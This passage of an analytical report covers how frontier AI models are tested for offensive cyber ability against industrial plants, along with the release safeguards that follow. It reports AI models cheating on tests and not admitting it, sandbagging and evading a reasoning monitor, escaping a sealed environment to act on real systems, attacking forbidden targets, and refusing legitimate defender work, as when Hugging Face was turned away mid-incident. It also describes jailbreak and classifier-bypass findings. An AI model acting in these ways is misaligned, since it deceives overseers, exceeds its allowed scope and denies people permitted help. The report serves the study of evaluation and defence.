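Booz Allen has a commercial interest in these results too. Its *OT Cybersecurity for Business* advertises three industrial security laboratories and more than 500 completed assessments, which suggests that the company has expertise but also a reason to find danger. Its better-known comparison of 18 American and Chinese models is a separate exercise. According to ExecutiveBiz's *Booz Allen Report Finds AI Model Can Run Full Intrusion Unaided*, the main finding of that comparison was that a model went from initial access to full control of a network, so it mostly concerns the stages of an attack before the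 intruder reaches the plant.

The Pacific Northwest National Laboratory (PNNL), a US government laboratory, worked with Anthropic on an experiment in the summer of 2025. Its researchers built a scaffold that let Claude Sonnet 4 turn plain-language instructions into attacks on a detailed simulation of a water treatment plant. The experiment was meant to help security teams, who replay a known attack, fix the weaknesses it reveals, then replay it to check the fixes. PNNL (2026) describes an attack of more than 100 steps that took three hours to reconstruct, a task that would normally have taken weeks.

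Claude had help, because the attack was a reconstruction and the researchers had written some of its tools in advance. Anthropic's *Experimenting with AI to defend critical infrastructure* reports that when one of these tools failed to get past a Windows security feature, Claude switched to another known technique. This resourcefulness is useful to an attacker, but it is an IT skill and involves no knowledge of water treatment.

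The security firm Forescout tested a narrower ability. Its researchers used Claude to adapt a working exploit for one PLC to a similar model from the same manufacturer. According to ITPro's *Security researchers warn of AI-powered PLC attacks in wake of Siemens advisories*, this took about eight and a half hours and $535.74 in tokens. Experts had to steer Claude past dead ends and false leads.

Differences between plants protect them partly because an attacker has to redo work for each kind of equipment. If adapting an exploit takes only a day and a few hundred dollars, this protection is weaker than it used to be. But the two devices in this test were closely related, and an attacker would still have to learn what each device controlled.

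### What the developers publish

Among the large developers, Anthropic has published the clearest example of an industrial test, the PNNL experiment. It was a demonstration for defenders with a model that is now old, and Anthropic did not present it as a test of whether a model had crossed a threshold. The tests in Anthropic's recent system cards, such as ExploitGym in the September card for Claude Mythos 5.1, concentrate on software. Some newer PLCs run Linux, so ExploitGym's Linux flaws are somewhat relevant to industrial plants, but none of its tasks involves a physical process.

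OpenAI's published evidence for GPT-6 Astra's Critical rating does not include a test of attacks on industrial control systems either. No comparable test from Google DeepMind, Meta, Microsoft, Amazon or xAI is widely known. Any of these companies may test privately or rely on government testers, so an assessor should ask them directly.

This is awkward because some companies have said that industrial attacks are among the risks that worry them. Microsoft's High threshold names critical infrastructure. OpenAI's formal definition of High does not, but the company's *Strengthening cyber resilience* says a model reaches that level if it can either develop zero-day exploits against well-defended systems or meaningfully help with "complex, stealthy enterprise or industrial intrusion operations aimed at real-world effects".

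Either ability is enough for a High rating, so OpenAI can rate a model High without testing it on industrial control systems. Ruling out a High rating is harder, because a small model might be poor at finding zero-days and still give an intruder excellent advice about a pumping station, which a test on browsers would not detect. The lack of industrial tests therefore matters most when a developer concludes that a model is safe enough to release with lighter safeguards.

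### What a faithful test needs

A test of whether an AI model could interrupt a service needs to simulate the physical process, including how equipment breaks. Help Net Security reports that after the attack on the Israeli food producer, engineers spent most of a week rebuilding the refrigeration system, partly because the replacement compressors did not match the originals. A simulator that tracked only valve positions and room temperatures would have shown the food getting warmer but not the destroyed compressors, which were the main reason the repair took so long.

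The test plant also needs a working safety system, which testers may have to build themselves. *CTI-driven cyber range scenario* (2026), a thesis that recreates the Triton attack, used a custom simulator for the safety system, and the simulated attack succeeded in manipulating it. In the real attack, the safety controllers detected an inconsistency in their programs and shut the plant down. A simulator reproduces that kind of protection only if its author knows about it and includes it.

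A realistic test also needs a defender who responds to the attack. *Dynamic Cyber Ranges* (2026) tested an AI attacker in two scenarios from military-style exercises, one of them a company network with about 20 machines. The attacker beat both when there was no defender. If strong models always beat a range, it cannot show which of them is more dangerous or how much a good operator could limit the damage.

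Locked Shields, a NATO cyber defense exercise in Estonia, comes closer to what is needed. The SANS Institute built an environment for it with nearly 70 pieces of real industrial control equipment, including PLCs and operator workstations. The defenders have to keep a power generation system running, and Tim Conway of SANS describes the main task as operating infrastructure "through a successful attack". The exercise tests people rather than AI models, and SANS notes that almost all the participants are military, with little everyday experience of such equipment. Experienced plant operators would be better for testing a model, since the operators at the smaller Polish plant restored it without knowing that they were under attack.

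Testing a model on one type of plant is not enough, because its training data may happen to cover that type well. Brown, Pham and colleagues (2025) found in *ICS-SimLab* that most industrial testbeds simulate only one type of control system. They were concerned with intrusion detectors, which may work on one design and fail on another, but the same problem applies to AI attackers. Their software can simulate several kinds of plant, and they demonstrate it with a solar grid, a bottle-filling plant and a set of devices for electrical systems.

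The most neglected requirement is to score the attack by the service that people lose. For the imaginary water works, a simple measure is

customer-hours lost = N × max(0, T − V/d)

where N is the number of customers, T is how many hours the pump is off, V is the water in the tank and d is how much the town uses per hour. Suppose there are 2,000 customers, and the tank holds 600 cubic meters, enough for 24 hours at 25 cubic meters per hour. If an agent stops the pump and the operator restarts it manually after five hours, the loss is zero. If the agent keeps it off for 30 hours, the loss is 2,000 × 6, or 12,000 customer-hours. A test that checked only whether the pump stopped would give both attacks full marks.

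By the same measure, the 2015 attack in Ukraine caused at most 1.35 million customer-hours of outage, since about 225,000 customers lost power for up to six hours. The measure leaves out water that keeps flowing but is unsafe to drink, and it counts an hour without power equally for a hospital and a house, although the hospital's outage is much worse. Testers would need to record such harms separately.

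### What simulators and hardware get wrong

A simulator that runs entirely in software is cheap. Brown and colleagues' software, for example, runs on one computer. Simulated attacks, such as flooding a town, don't hurt anyone. Testers can also reset the simulator after every attempt and run a model on many copies at once.

But a simulated plant reproduces only what its programmers chose to model. Its PLCs are usually programs that imitate real ones, so they may lack both the flaws and the fragility of old equipment. An agent that scans the network carelessly might freeze a real controller, as the ping sweeps did, but have no effect on a simulated one. It might also succeed because of a bug in the simulator that no real plant has. These differences can make a model look weaker or stronger than it is.

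Several of the simulators that Brown and colleagues review use Modbus, a simple, open protocol that they call the most widely used in industry. Models' training data probably includes a great deal about it. A good result on such a simulator may not carry over to a plant whose equipment uses a manufacturer's proprietary protocol.

Physical testbeds avoid some of these problems because they use real controllers, pumps and sensors. One of the best known is SWaT, a small six-stage water purification plant in Singapore. Brown and colleagues consider it highly realistic but impractical for other researchers to copy. Small plants also behave differently from large ones. An attack on a tank that empties in ten minutes takes effect sooner than it would in a town with a day's supply of water.

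Time on a testbed is scarce too. SUTD's *CISS 2025 Finals Briefing* (2025) describes a live attack exercise in September 2025 that gave teams access to SWaT and to separate testbeds for water distribution and power. Each session included one hour on the power testbed alone and three hours on all three testbeds. GPT-6.2 Astra's median run on Zero Energy took 15.4 hours. Ten runs of that length would take 154 hours, or nearly 39 such sessions, not counting time to reset the plant between runs.

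Real equipment can also break during testing. Forescout's experiment accidentally destroyed hardware, according to OECD's *AI-Assisted Exploit Development Destroys Industrial Hardware in PLC Security Test* (2026). The accident is a useful warning of the damage a clumsy attack could do, but repeating a test ten times is impractical if each run destroys a controller.

Hybrid testbeds connect real controllers to a simulated physical process. This preserves the controllers' quirks without requiring a real physical process, though the physical effects are only as accurate as the simulation. Testers could reasonably run an AI model many times against simulated systems, then repeat a few of its successful attacks on hybrid or physical equipment to see whether they still work.

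The US government already has a suitable place for these tests. Industrial Cyber's *Idaho National Laboratory's CELR research zone delivers interactive test site* describes CELR, a shared laboratory resource with real control hardware and 16 scenarios for different sectors. Users can follow an attack from the internet through an office network to physical damage. PNNL ran its experiment with Claude on one of CELR's platforms. Anthropic acknowledges that it could not have done the work without PNNL's expertise and equipment, and most other developers probably could not either.

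### Whether office networks are a fair substitute

Because there are so few industrial tests, assessors usually have to judge the risk to plants from results on office networks. This is reasonable for attacks that interrupt a service through its office computers, as at Colonial Pipeline. It is also partly reasonable for attacks that continue into the plant, because earlier models failed at the IT steps on Cooling Tower. The newer version of Mythos Preview did better on both AISI ranges, which is consistent with the same skills helping on each, but two versions of one model are weak evidence for a general rule.

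Tests on office networks are a poor substitute for tests on industrial control systems when the attacker does not need to go through an office network. Many of the American water systems that attackers hit in 2026 had PLCs connected directly to the internet. GPT-5.6 Sol failed every attempt at Zero Energy, but that gives water utilities with this setup almost no reassurance, because their attackers would not face a hardened Windows network.

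They are also a poor guide to lasting damage, which depends more on understanding the equipment. The experts who spoke to Alspach think AI is making the need for that understanding less of a barrier, and the Frenos and Booz Allen results give this view some support. A range with no physical process cannot show whether the experts are right.

If a model takes over a well-defended office network, an assessor should therefore assume that it could help an attacker reach many plants and briefly stop some equipment. The assessor should not treat a failure on the same network as evidence that the model is harmless to plants. How much longer the model could make an outage last is still largely a guess. It would help a great deal to test the same named models both on an office range and from inside a simulated plant, and AISI already has most of what it would need.

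## Drawing out full ability and spotting misleading results

A model's score on a cyber range or a simulated plant depends partly on how testers ran the test. A model that fails to stop a pump may lack the skill, or it may have run out of tokens just before the last step. Testers call the effort to bring out a model's full ability elicitation. Too little elicitation can lead a developer to release a dangerous model with light safeguards. Other testing mistakes make a model look more dangerous than it is, which may keep a useful tool from defenders.

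### The evaluator's choices

Developers usually need to test a model with its safeguards off when they compare it with a threshold, because someone might steal the model or get around its filters. For some tests, OpenAI uses a "helpful-only" version, which answers requests that the released model would refuse.

Testers also choose how long the model reasons before it acts. OpenAI's *GPT-5.6 August Updates* explained that the company tests capabilities at maximum reasoning effort "to get an upper bound". A month later, OpenAI's system card for GPT-6 Astra called such results a lower bound, because better prompts, extra training, longer runs or a different scaffold might bring out more capability. The later description is more accurate, because maximum effort is only the highest setting OpenAI offers, and an attacker could still get better results by improving the scaffold.

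The number of attempts changes the result too. OpenAI reports that Astra solved nine of ten long attack scenarios from Irregular at least once, but its average success rate was 59 percent. GPT-5.6 Sol solved six at least once, with an average of 27 percent. The number of scenarios solved at least once is the better measure of the threat from an attacker who can retry unnoticed, while the average is more relevant when an attacker will get only one chance at a closely watched company.

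The token budget may be the easiest setting to get wrong. AISI found that raising it from 10 million to 100 million tokens improved results on its ranges by up to 59 percent. Because each tenfold increase added about the same number of steps, the average number of steps at a budget of B million tokens is about

steps(B) = steps(10) + k × log10(B / 10)

where k is the number added each time. For Claude Opus 4.6 on The Last Ones, steps(10) was 9.8 and k was about 6. Each doubling of the budget therefore added about 1.8 steps. If the trend continued, a billion tokens would get the model through roughly 22 of the 32 steps, at a price of about $850 per run. A criminal group hoping for a million-dollar ransom could easily pay that, so a test that stops at 100 million tokens may stop well before the attacker would.

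A low token budget also makes progress look smaller than it is. Recent models benefit most from a larger budget, so AISI's limit of 2.5 million tokens for measuring time horizons understates the abilities of the newest models more than those of older ones.

Testers often receive a checkpoint, a version of the model saved before training ends. Results can change between checkpoints, as they did with Claude Mythos Preview, so a developer that tests an early checkpoint should at least repeat the most important tests on the version it releases.

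### Trials with people

None of these settings shows how much a model helps a person. Researchers measure that with a human uplift trial. They recruit people with similar skills, randomly assign each to work with or without the model, and give everyone the same tasks. Random assignment makes the two groups alike on average, so if their results differ by more than chance would explain, the model is probably the cause. *Principles and Guidelines for Randomized Controlled Trials in AI Evaluation* (2026) avoids "uplift" as its main term because the word assumes an improvement. This caution is reasonable, since a model could also make a novice confident in an approach that doesn't work.

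RAND, a US research organization, ran the main recent trial on cyberattacks for AISI between September 2025 and January 2026. *Investigating the potential use of frontier AI models for offensive cyberattacks* (Aguirre, van Soest and colleagues, 2026) describes the trial, in which half of the 157 participants had access to models such as GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4.1. The participants attempted three attack chains. Almost nobody finished the harder ones, with or without AI. On the easiest chain, AI raised the completion rate by 18 percentage points among novices and by 5 points among people with technical backgrounds.

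Most of the differences were not statistically significant, but AI may still have made a difference. If each group had 40 novices, and 20 percent finished without AI and 38 percent with it, the standard error of the difference would be √(0.2 × 0.8 / 40 + 0.38 × 0.62 / 40), or about 0.10. The 95 percent interval for the uplift would run from just below zero to about 37 points, so the trial could not rule out either no effect or a very large one. To have an 80 percent chance of detecting an 18-point effect, it would need about 96 novices in each group, more people than RAND recruited across all skill levels.

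The novices gained most on the first questions of each chain. Aguirre and colleagues think AI gave them basic skills or the motivation to continue, rather than helping equally at every step. Refusals slowed participants down. Half of the participants with AI had a request refused, and 40 percent of those participants had to follow up three or more times.

A hacking contest gives weaker evidence of the same pattern. Help Net Security's *What happens when AI teams compete against human hackers* compares 120 teams that used AI agents with 958 that did not. About 73 percent of the AI-assisted teams finished at least one challenge, against 46 percent of the others. The AI-assisted teams' solve rate was 3.2 times as high overall but only 1.69 times as high among the top 5 percent, and the best team without AI beat the best team with it. Teams were not randomly assigned to use AI, so those that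 did may already have been more motivated or more skilled.

RAND's trial was out of date almost as soon as it appeared. In *AI agents put offensive cyber within reach of novices*, Sperisen, Aguirre and colleagues (2026) gave the same challenges to Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, running Sonnet 4.6 and Opus 4.6. The agents solved every challenge, each in under an hour, for less than $20 in total. The researchers' prompts contained no real security knowledge, and a person stepped in only when a process hung. In RAND's trial, people using chatbots had eight hours and mostly failed. The retest changed both the model and the scaffold, so it cannot show which change mattered more, but a criminal can also change both.

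Uplift trials are rarer than tests of models working alone, partly because they take longer and require researchers to recruit and pay participants. Testers can rerun an agent overnight, but *Measuring skill-based uplift from AI in a real biological laboratory* (2025) estimates that the ethics review, experiment and analysis for an uplift trial can take weeks to months, while the models keep changing.

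It is also hard to make participants follow a study's rules. *STREAM (ChemBio)* (2025), a reporting standard for chemical and biological tests, warns that participants in the control group may use AI after hours, encounter it through a search engine, or share answers with people they know. If a quarter of the control group secretly used AI and got its full benefit, a true uplift of 18 points would be measured as 13.5.

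A trial with novices now adds little for tasks that an agent can finish alone. Trials are still useful where a person contributes something the model lacks, as an experienced plant engineer might. RAND's challenges covered networks, operating systems and software flaws, so their results do not settle that case.

### Errors that distort a score

The table lists common errors, starting with those that make a model look weaker than it is.

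| Error | Effect | Sign | Remedy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Poor scaffold | Weaker | The model forgets earlier findings or keeps misusing a tool | Try several scaffolds, tuned on separate practice tasks |
| Early stopping | Weaker | The score is still rising when the budget runs out | Raise the budget, or publish the score at several budgets |
| Refusals | Weaker | The model declines or gives a deliberately incomplete answer | Test a version that does not refuse, and count refusals separately |
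| Deliberate underperformance | Weaker | The model fails tasks much like others it solves easily | Compare disguised versions of a task, or train the model briefly on correct solutions |
| Leaked answers | Stronger | The model reaches the answer without the work it should require | Use new, private tasks, and reset the targets after each run |
| Planted weaknesses | Stronger | The model does well on purpose-built networks but poorly on real products | Include real software with nothing planted |
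| Absent defenders | Stronger | The model succeeds with noisy actions that a security team would notice | Add defenders, or record when an alert would have gone off |
| Faulty setup | Stronger | The model takes a route the builders did not intend | Have people try the task first, then check how the model succeeded |

The way testers count refusals can determine whether a model's score crosses a warning level. On one of OpenAI's biology tests, Astra scored 63 percent. When OpenAI counted refusals and deliberately incomplete answers as successes, the score rose to 90 percent, above its warning level of 80 percent. Excluding those answers would give 63 / 73, or about 86 percent. An assessor who saw only the 63 percent might have concluded that the model was safe.

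Deliberate underperformance, or sandbagging, is much harder to correct. OpenAI instructed Astra to do badly on a multiple-choice test of dangerous knowledge, and its accuracy fell from 85 to 69 percent. A second model monitored Astra's reasoning for signs of sandbagging. When the instructions also told Astra to avoid detection, the monitor caught fewer than 11 percent of the questions Astra had failed on purpose, compared with nearly all for Sol. OpenAI concluded that it probably could not reliably catch Astra if it tried to sandbag covertly. The experiment shows that Astra can sandbag when told to, but is not evidence that it did so in its cyber tests.

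Answers can leak in ways that test builders don't expect. In another of OpenAI's biology tests, early versions of Astra used the name of a setting on the test computer to work out how many answers were correct. In RAND's retest, one model used progress that a different model had left on the target. Sperisen and colleagues point out that a real intruder could do the same on a system whose owner had only partly cleaned up after an earlier attack. Even so, leftover progress inflates the score of whichever model goes second.

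Models also look for shortcuts themselves. AISI calls it cheating when a model acts outside the scope of a test, and every model it checked for this tried to cheat. The share of runs with an attempt ranged from 7.8 percent for Mythos Preview to 14.1 percent for GPT-5.4, according to The Decoder's *Every frontier AI model tested by Britain's safety institute tried to cheat*. If every cheating run succeeded and would otherwise have failed, cheating could add 14 percentage points to GPT-5.4's score. The true effect is surely smaller, because some attempts fail and some of those runs would have succeeded without cheating.

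Testers have to check what the model did to find out whether it cheated, because AISI found that models did not reliably admit to cheating and often did not mention it in their reasoning. A long run can produce far more text than anyone could read closely, so AISI has released a tool called Transect that helps evaluators decide which parts to inspect. These checks can also reveal builders' mistakes, such as the router fault in Zero Energy.

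Adding defenders is probably the most expensive remedy. Sperisen and colleagues note that the result then depends on how good the defenders are, so testers would need to use the same team or defensive software for every model they compare. AISI has said it is adding active defenses to its ranges.

### When models recognize a test

A model may behave differently if it detects that it is being tested. Testers usually measure this awareness by counting how often the model's written reasoning mentions a possible test. OpenAI replayed past coding jobs from its own staff and found such remarks in 9.6 percent of Astra's runs, compared with 2.8 percent of Sol's. Apollo Research, an outside group that tests models for deception, found them in 41 percent of Astra's runs at a high reasoning setting and 51 percent at the maximum. For GPT-5.5, the figure at the high setting was 28 percent. Mowshowitz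 quotes OpenAI's finding that GPT-6.2 Astra shows still more signs of awareness than GPT-6 Astra.

These rates are probably underestimates, because a model can recognize a test without writing it down. It may also need few clues. When AISI put an agent in an isolated environment on its own research platform, the agent identified the institute by name and worked out who was operating it, despite AISI's efforts to prevent this.

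Test awareness undermines low cyber scores more than high ones. A model cannot fake an exploit that works, so Astra's successes against a browser and an operating system remain good evidence whether or not it believed it was being tested. A failure is harder to interpret because the model might have held back, and OpenAI's experiment suggests that the company's monitors could miss this. A finding that a model is too weak to need strong safeguards therefore deserves more suspicion than a Critical rating.

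Awareness of being tested can also raise a model's score. A model that recognizes a security puzzle can infer that a solution exists and keep looking, while on a real network it might reasonably give up. Testers could estimate this effect by telling the model in half the runs that the target may have no flaw.

Test recognition is a more serious problem for tests of behavior. Apollo concluded that Astra's low rates of misconduct were not substantial evidence about how it would behave elsewhere, because the model often recognized Apollo's tests and the testing period was short. The same doubt applies to any test of whether an agent stays within its permitted targets.

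### Incidents during testing

In 2026, agents under test at OpenAI, AISI and Anthropic acted against real systems. OpenAI's models escaped an environment that was meant to be sealed. The agents in the AISI exercise, which involved seven models and 122 runs, had internet access by design, while Anthropic's models had it by mistake. The Next Web's *Anthropic scanned 481 million transcripts to find four models* reports that all the cases in Anthropic's later review came from tests built by one outside partner.

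Impossible tasks seem to have made cheating worse. CyberScoop describes a model that kept trying to cheat after AISI accidentally gave it a task with no solution. *Substantive Frontier Model Evaluation for Beginners*, from the Washington think tank CSIS, cites a timeline in which OpenAI's models had cheated weeks before the Hugging Face incident, on training tasks that were impossible by mistake. OpenAI fixed the immediate flaws and resumed training, but with hindsight it should have stopped for longer. It did so in August, when it paused part of the training of its latest models for two weeks to strengthen isolation, monitoring and security logs, according to Campus Technology's *OpenAI's Astra Model Reaches Critical Cyber Threshold* (2026).

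Anthropic also tightened its testing rules after the incidents. Its *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) asks partners who test unreleased models with reduced safeguards to keep the models offline by default and to verify this before every evaluation. Partners should also confirm that each task has a solution. A monitor must follow the model's reasoning, actions and network traffic during the run, and stop it if the model leaves the permitted scope. Before the incidents, Anthropic had generally reviewed only a sample of transcripts after a run had ended.

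Anthropic also wants every prompt to state which targets and actions are allowed, as instructions rather than claims about the environment. Its models were falsely told that they had no internet access, which may have led them to doubt that the systems they saw were real. The instruction "You should not access the internet" applies even if someone has left a connection open.

There is some evidence that clear instructions help. AISI ran Astra through simulated cyber tests in which internet access seemed to be available, and OpenAI published the results. Astra acted against outside targets in 60 of 499 runs when the prompt did not mention the internet, and in 2 of 500 when the prompt more clearly ruled out internet access. At the second rate, 10,000 runs would still produce about 40 violations. Astra also often considered that the setting might be simulated, so its behavior on a real network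 could be better or worse.

OpenAI has added a test of whether models respect such limits. It gives a model extremely hard security tasks and places an easier, off-limits target nearby. At maximum effort, Sol made a serious attempt on the forbidden target in 55 percent of runs, while Astra never did. OpenAI warns that the results are limited evidence about other situations because the test covers only two planted services.

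The new precautions can distort scores. If a monitor stops a run by mistake and the testers record a failure, the model looks weaker than it is. Testers should therefore report stopped runs separately from failures, as they should with refusals. Testers could make up for the limits on internet access by providing an offline library of manuals and public research. For an industrial test, that library would need to include documentation for the plant's controllers.

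## Deciding who may use the model, and with what safeguards

Testers usually measure a model's cyber ability with its safeguards off, but most people will use it with them on. A release decision therefore depends on who will have access and how well the safeguards will work, as well as on the test scores. A developer that finds a dangerous ability can keep the model to itself, give it to selected organizations, or offer it to everyone with the dangerous functions blocked. It can also publish the model's weights (the numbers that make up the trained model), which is the only one of these choices it can't reverse.

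GPT-6 Astra's Critical rating required OpenAI to guard against people misusing the model and against the model taking unauthorized actions itself. The misuse safeguards had to prevent the kinds of attack named in the Critical criteria. Those criteria cover only hardened targets, but in practice the safeguards block much more.

### Claude Mythos Preview and Project Glasswing

In April 2026, Anthropic decided not to sell Claude Mythos Preview to the public. Instead, through a program called Project Glasswing, it gave the model to about 50 organizations, including large technology, cloud, security and financial firms, so they could find and fix flaws in important software before attackers had similar tools. *Claude Mythos Preview Raises Security Worries* reports that this was the first time Anthropic had published a model card, its safety report on a model, without also selling the model. In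 *Anthropic’s Project Glasswing—restricting Claude Mythos to security researchers—sounds necessary to me*, the software developer Willison (2026) accepted the company's reasoning because the model had already found serious flaws in every major operating system and browser. By early June, Anthropic was adding about 150 organizations in more than 15 countries, according to MIT Sloan Management Review Middle East's *Anthropic Releases Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5*.

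Anthropic released a model of this class to the public on June 9, nine weeks after the restricted release. The same underlying model came in two forms. Claude Fable 5 was available to everyone with strong safeguards, and Claude Mythos 5 was available to Glasswing partners with its cyber safeguards lifted. Anthropic justified the general release by citing progress on its safeguards. It did not argue that the model was less dangerous than Mythos Preview, or that its partners had finished fixing the flaws.

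Anthropic has since widened access in stages. In October, it divided its Cyber Verification Program for security professionals into three tiers, all of which include Claude Mythos 5.1. Its large business customers can also use Mythos 5 to scan their own code, according to Anthropic's *Bringing the cybersecurity capabilities of Claude Mythos 5 to more defenders*. In *Claude Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2* (2026), published on November 9, Anthropic kept the same division, and organizations can apply for the Mythos version. Mowshowitz's *Fable and Mythos 5.2* (2026) confirms that the two differ only in their safeguards.

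On October 8, six months after the first Glasswing partners got Mythos Preview, Anthropic (2026) announced a dedicated program for defenders of operational technology (OT). The program brings them models, on-site engineers and threat research, starting with power, water and transport.

### GPT-6 Astra and Daybreak

OpenAI released Astra to the public on September 3, less than four weeks after it first announced that the model might be Critical. Android Central's *OpenAI launches GPT-6 Astra with hacking risks in check* reports that the public version could help with defensive tasks such as secure code review but would not create exploits. A small group of testers got access to the model's full cyber abilities. Forlini (2026) reports in *OpenAI to limit access to Astra model’s advanced cyber features* that the group included the US government and organizations that protect critical infrastructure,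 though OpenAI would not name them.

Other defenders apply through Daybreak, OpenAI's cybersecurity program, which gained two access tiers in August. OpenAI's *Expanding Daybreak as the Cyber Defense Window Narrows* (2026) recommends that most defenders use Daybreak Blue for work such as finding flaws, analyzing malware and responding to incidents. Daybreak Red gives access to models trained for advanced work, such as building exploits to confirm that a flaw is real.

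OpenAI has made the tiers stricter for its stronger models. According to its help page for Daybreak, Blue reduces refusals on GPT-5.6 Sol, but on GPT-6 Astra it does so only within an organization that also has Red approval. GPT-6.2 Astra and GPT-6.2 Sol keep their standard safeguards unless the user has Red, and GPT-6 Cyber needs a separate approval as well. Individuals can't apply for Red, so a self-employed consultant who looks after several small waterworks could get Blue but would still face the standard safeguards on GPT-6.2 Astra.

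| | Anthropic | OpenAI |
|---|---|---|
| First outside access | April: Mythos Preview, for about 50 organizations | September: Astra's full cyber abilities, for a small unnamed group |
| General release | June: Fable 5, nine weeks later | September: Astra with safeguards, at about the same time |
| Latest public models | Fable 5.2 | GPT-6.2 Astra and GPT-6.2 Sol |
| Access with fewer safeguards | Mythos 5.2, by application | GPT-6.2 models with Daybreak Red; GPT-6 Cyber with separate approval |

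The two policies now look much alike, and the main difference was the nine-week delay. OpenAI relied on its safeguards from the first day. If Fable 5's safeguards had failed in June, attackers still could not have exploited the flaws that Glasswing partners had already fixed. But OpenAI had less to gain from a long delay, because Mythos-class models had been on sale for almost three months.

### Why the same request can be harmless or dangerous

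A defender and an attacker can ask a model to find the same flaw in nearly the same words, so the developer cannot tell from the request which of them has permission. *Expanding the Cyber Verification Program* (Anthropic, 2026) gives this dual-use problem as the reason Anthropic's public models block most cyber work.

The problem is worse because attackers are rare. Suppose 1,000 of a million security requests come from attackers, and a filter blocks 99 percent of those and 5 percent of the rest. The filter would block 990 harmful requests and miss 10, but it would also block 49,950 harmless ones, so about 98 percent of the requests it blocks would be harmless.

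Now suppose the developer turns the filter off but admits only vetted users, and that 1 in 100,000 of their requests is harmful. A million requests would again include ten harmful ones, but no defender would be refused, which is the main attraction of trusted access. These figures are invented, and real vetting may work less well. An attacker who steals a vetted account could also do much more with it than with ten requests that get past a filter by chance.

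For public models, Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) describes a "safety margin", the deliberate blocking of some requests that Anthropic considers probably harmless. Anthropic made this margin much larger for Fable 5 than for earlier models. At launch, it reported that the safeguards affected fewer than 5 percent of sessions on average. But most users never ask about security, so a security team would run into the safeguards far more often.

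### What each layer does, and what testers found

Developers use several layers of safeguards because each one sometimes fails. The first is refusal training, which teaches the model to decline harmful requests. Developers test it with jailbreaks, which are prompts meant to get around a model's safeguards. Astra refused 91.5 percent of requests in OpenAI's cyber jailbreak tests, compared with 59 percent for GPT-5.6 Sol.

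That is a large improvement, but an attacker can try again. If each attempt had an independent 8.5 percent chance of success, at least one of eight attempts would succeed about half the time. Progress can also reverse. OpenAI found that the GPT-6.2 models resisted jailbreaks less well in some respects, so it changed what the models refuse. Mowshowitz credits the company with reporting this plainly but says the change only partly fixed the problem.

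The second layer is a set of classifiers, separate AI systems that check requests and answers and can block them. When Fable 5's classifiers flagged a cyber request, the weaker Claude Opus 4.8 answered it instead. In cyber tests that Anthropic ran with the classifiers set to block, Fable 5 made no progress, but nobody was trying to evade the classifiers.

Tests in which people try to break the safeguards are more informative. An outside bug bounty, which pays people for weaknesses they report, produced no universal jailbreak (one that unlocks a wide range of harmful behavior) in more than 1,000 hours. Fable 5 also complied with none of another outside tester's harmful single-message requests, even when the tester used 30 publicly known jailbreak techniques. However, Britain's AISI made progress toward a universal jailbreak in a brief first round of testing. Anthropic reported all of these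 results itself, and it thinks preventing every universal jailbreak is probably impossible.

Researchers at Amazon then found a narrower way around Fable 5's safeguards. They got the model to identify several software flaws and, in one case, to write code demonstrating an exploit. Anthropic found that weaker models, including GPT-5.5 and the Chinese model Kimi K2.7, could identify the same flaws, and that every model it tried could write the same demonstration. Anthropic trained a new classifier that blocks the technique in more than 99 percent of cases but also blocks harmless programming requests more often (Poireault, 2026, *Anthropic's Fable 5 and Mythos 5 Are Back with New Security Guardrails*).

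If Anthropic's comparison is right, the Amazon technique gave attackers almost nothing new. Anthropic, Amazon, Microsoft, Google and others are drafting a common scale that would rate a jailbreak by how far it takes an attacker beyond existing tools, how many kinds of attack it helps with, how much work it takes to use, and how easily others could find it. The Amazon technique would score very low on the first criterion, so a developer could fix it without treating it as an emergency.

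Account monitoring, the third layer, looks for patterns across many requests. An attacker can split an intrusion into steps that each look innocent, and the group behind the 2025 espionage campaign told Claude the work was defensive testing. For this reason, Anthropic keeps all traffic on its Mythos-class models for 30 days. OpenAI makes its models refuse more requests from accounts it considers high-risk. Neither company said in its launch announcement how many attackers its monitoring catches, so outsiders can't judge this layer as well as the first two.

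OpenAI also monitors all of Astra's tool use for actions the model takes without authorization. This monitoring relies partly on the model's written reasoning. OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) warns that Astra is less likely than Sol to include incriminating information in its reasoning, and that it could sometimes evade monitors when testers asked it to carry out sabotage. Reading the model's reasoning therefore seems to be getting less reliable as a safeguard.

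Identity checks let developers relax other safeguards for people they trust. OpenAI verifies applicants' identities, asks what they plan to do and requires legal promises. Since September, individual users of OpenAI's Daybreak have also needed a hardware security key, a small device that makes a stolen password much less useful. Approved users of Anthropic's program accept closer monitoring in exchange for fewer filters, according to LeMagIT's *Cybersécurité et IA* (2026). The Daybreak announcement gives no figure for how often OpenAI's vetting admits the wrong person.

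All of these layers depend on the model staying on the developer's computers. A thief who copied the weights could run the model without classifiers or monitoring, and could weaken its refusals with some further training. OpenAI has responded by isolating its systems more strictly and encrypting saved versions of the model. Its release-day summary describes outside testing of jailbreaks but mentions no outside test of whether the weights could be stolen.

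### What wrongful refusals cost defenders

Hugging Face tried to use Anthropic's models to respond when OpenAI's agents broke into its systems in July. Forlini reports that the models refused, so the company turned to an open-source Chinese model. A refusal during an attack delays the response and may lead the victim to use a weaker tool.

Other defenders had the same problem as Hugging Face. Axios' *OpenAI gives cyber defenders a less-restricted new model* (2026) reports that many met high refusal rates across the leading models. OpenAI tested for this with advanced requests, such as developing chains of exploits, and GPT-5.6 Sol completed 1.5 percent of them. Daybreak Blue, which removes the outer guardrails, raised the figure only to 2.0 percent, so nearly all of the remaining refusals came from the model's own training. GPT-5.6-Cyber, which OpenAI trained to refuse less, completed 95.0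 percent.

These requests were unusually sensitive, and a utility that wants help reading its logs would probably do much better. But OpenAI warned that Astra's checks might pause or stop legitimate tasks, including some with no obvious connection to security.

A utility that applies for trusted access after discovering an intruder may get its answer too late. Attackers who used ARTEX sometimes gained privileged access in less than three hours, and OpenAI reviews each Daybreak application before approving it. Utilities, or the contractors who look after their systems, would do better to apply in advance, and developers could offer faster approval during emergencies.

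### Open-weight models and distillation

A developer that publishes a model's weights gives up most of these safeguards, because anyone can then run the model without an account or a classifier.

Restricting the best models therefore delays attackers only until open-weight models catch up. The July assessment of Kimi K3 and the estimates for other open models put this lag at three to eight months. That range is reasonable for attacks on weakly defended networks, but the lag is probably longer for attacks on well-protected software, where Kimi K3 did much worse.

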